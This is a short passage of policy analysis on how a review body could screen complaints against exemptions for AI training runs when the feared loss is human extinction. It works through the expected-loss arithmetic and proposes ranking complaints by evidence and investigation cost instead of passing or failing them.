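The test no longer screens out weak complaints when the feared loss is extinction. If 8 billion lives are worth $10 million each, L is $80 quadrillion. With the same costs as before, a complaint passes if its chance of exposing a fatal exemption is more than about 1 in 13 billion. Nobody could confidently say that even a foolish complaint has a lower chance than that. At NRDC's figure of 1 in 200,000, the expected loss would be $400 billion, more than 60,000 times the cost of the review and the delay.

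The same arithmetic would forbid nearly every exemption, since no training run is certain to be safe to within one part in 13 billion. An applicant whose delayed project was safety research could also use it against the complaint, by claiming that three months' delay raised the risk of extinction by an equally tiny amount. D would then be as enormous as L.

A body with room for 15 reviews a year can avoid this by ranking complaints instead of passing or failing them. When every complainant alleges extinction, L is the same for all and doesn't affect the ranking. The order then depends on p and on the cost of investigating, so a complainant has to offer evidence. The FCC similarly requires petitions to give specific facts that, if true, would make the decision wrong.
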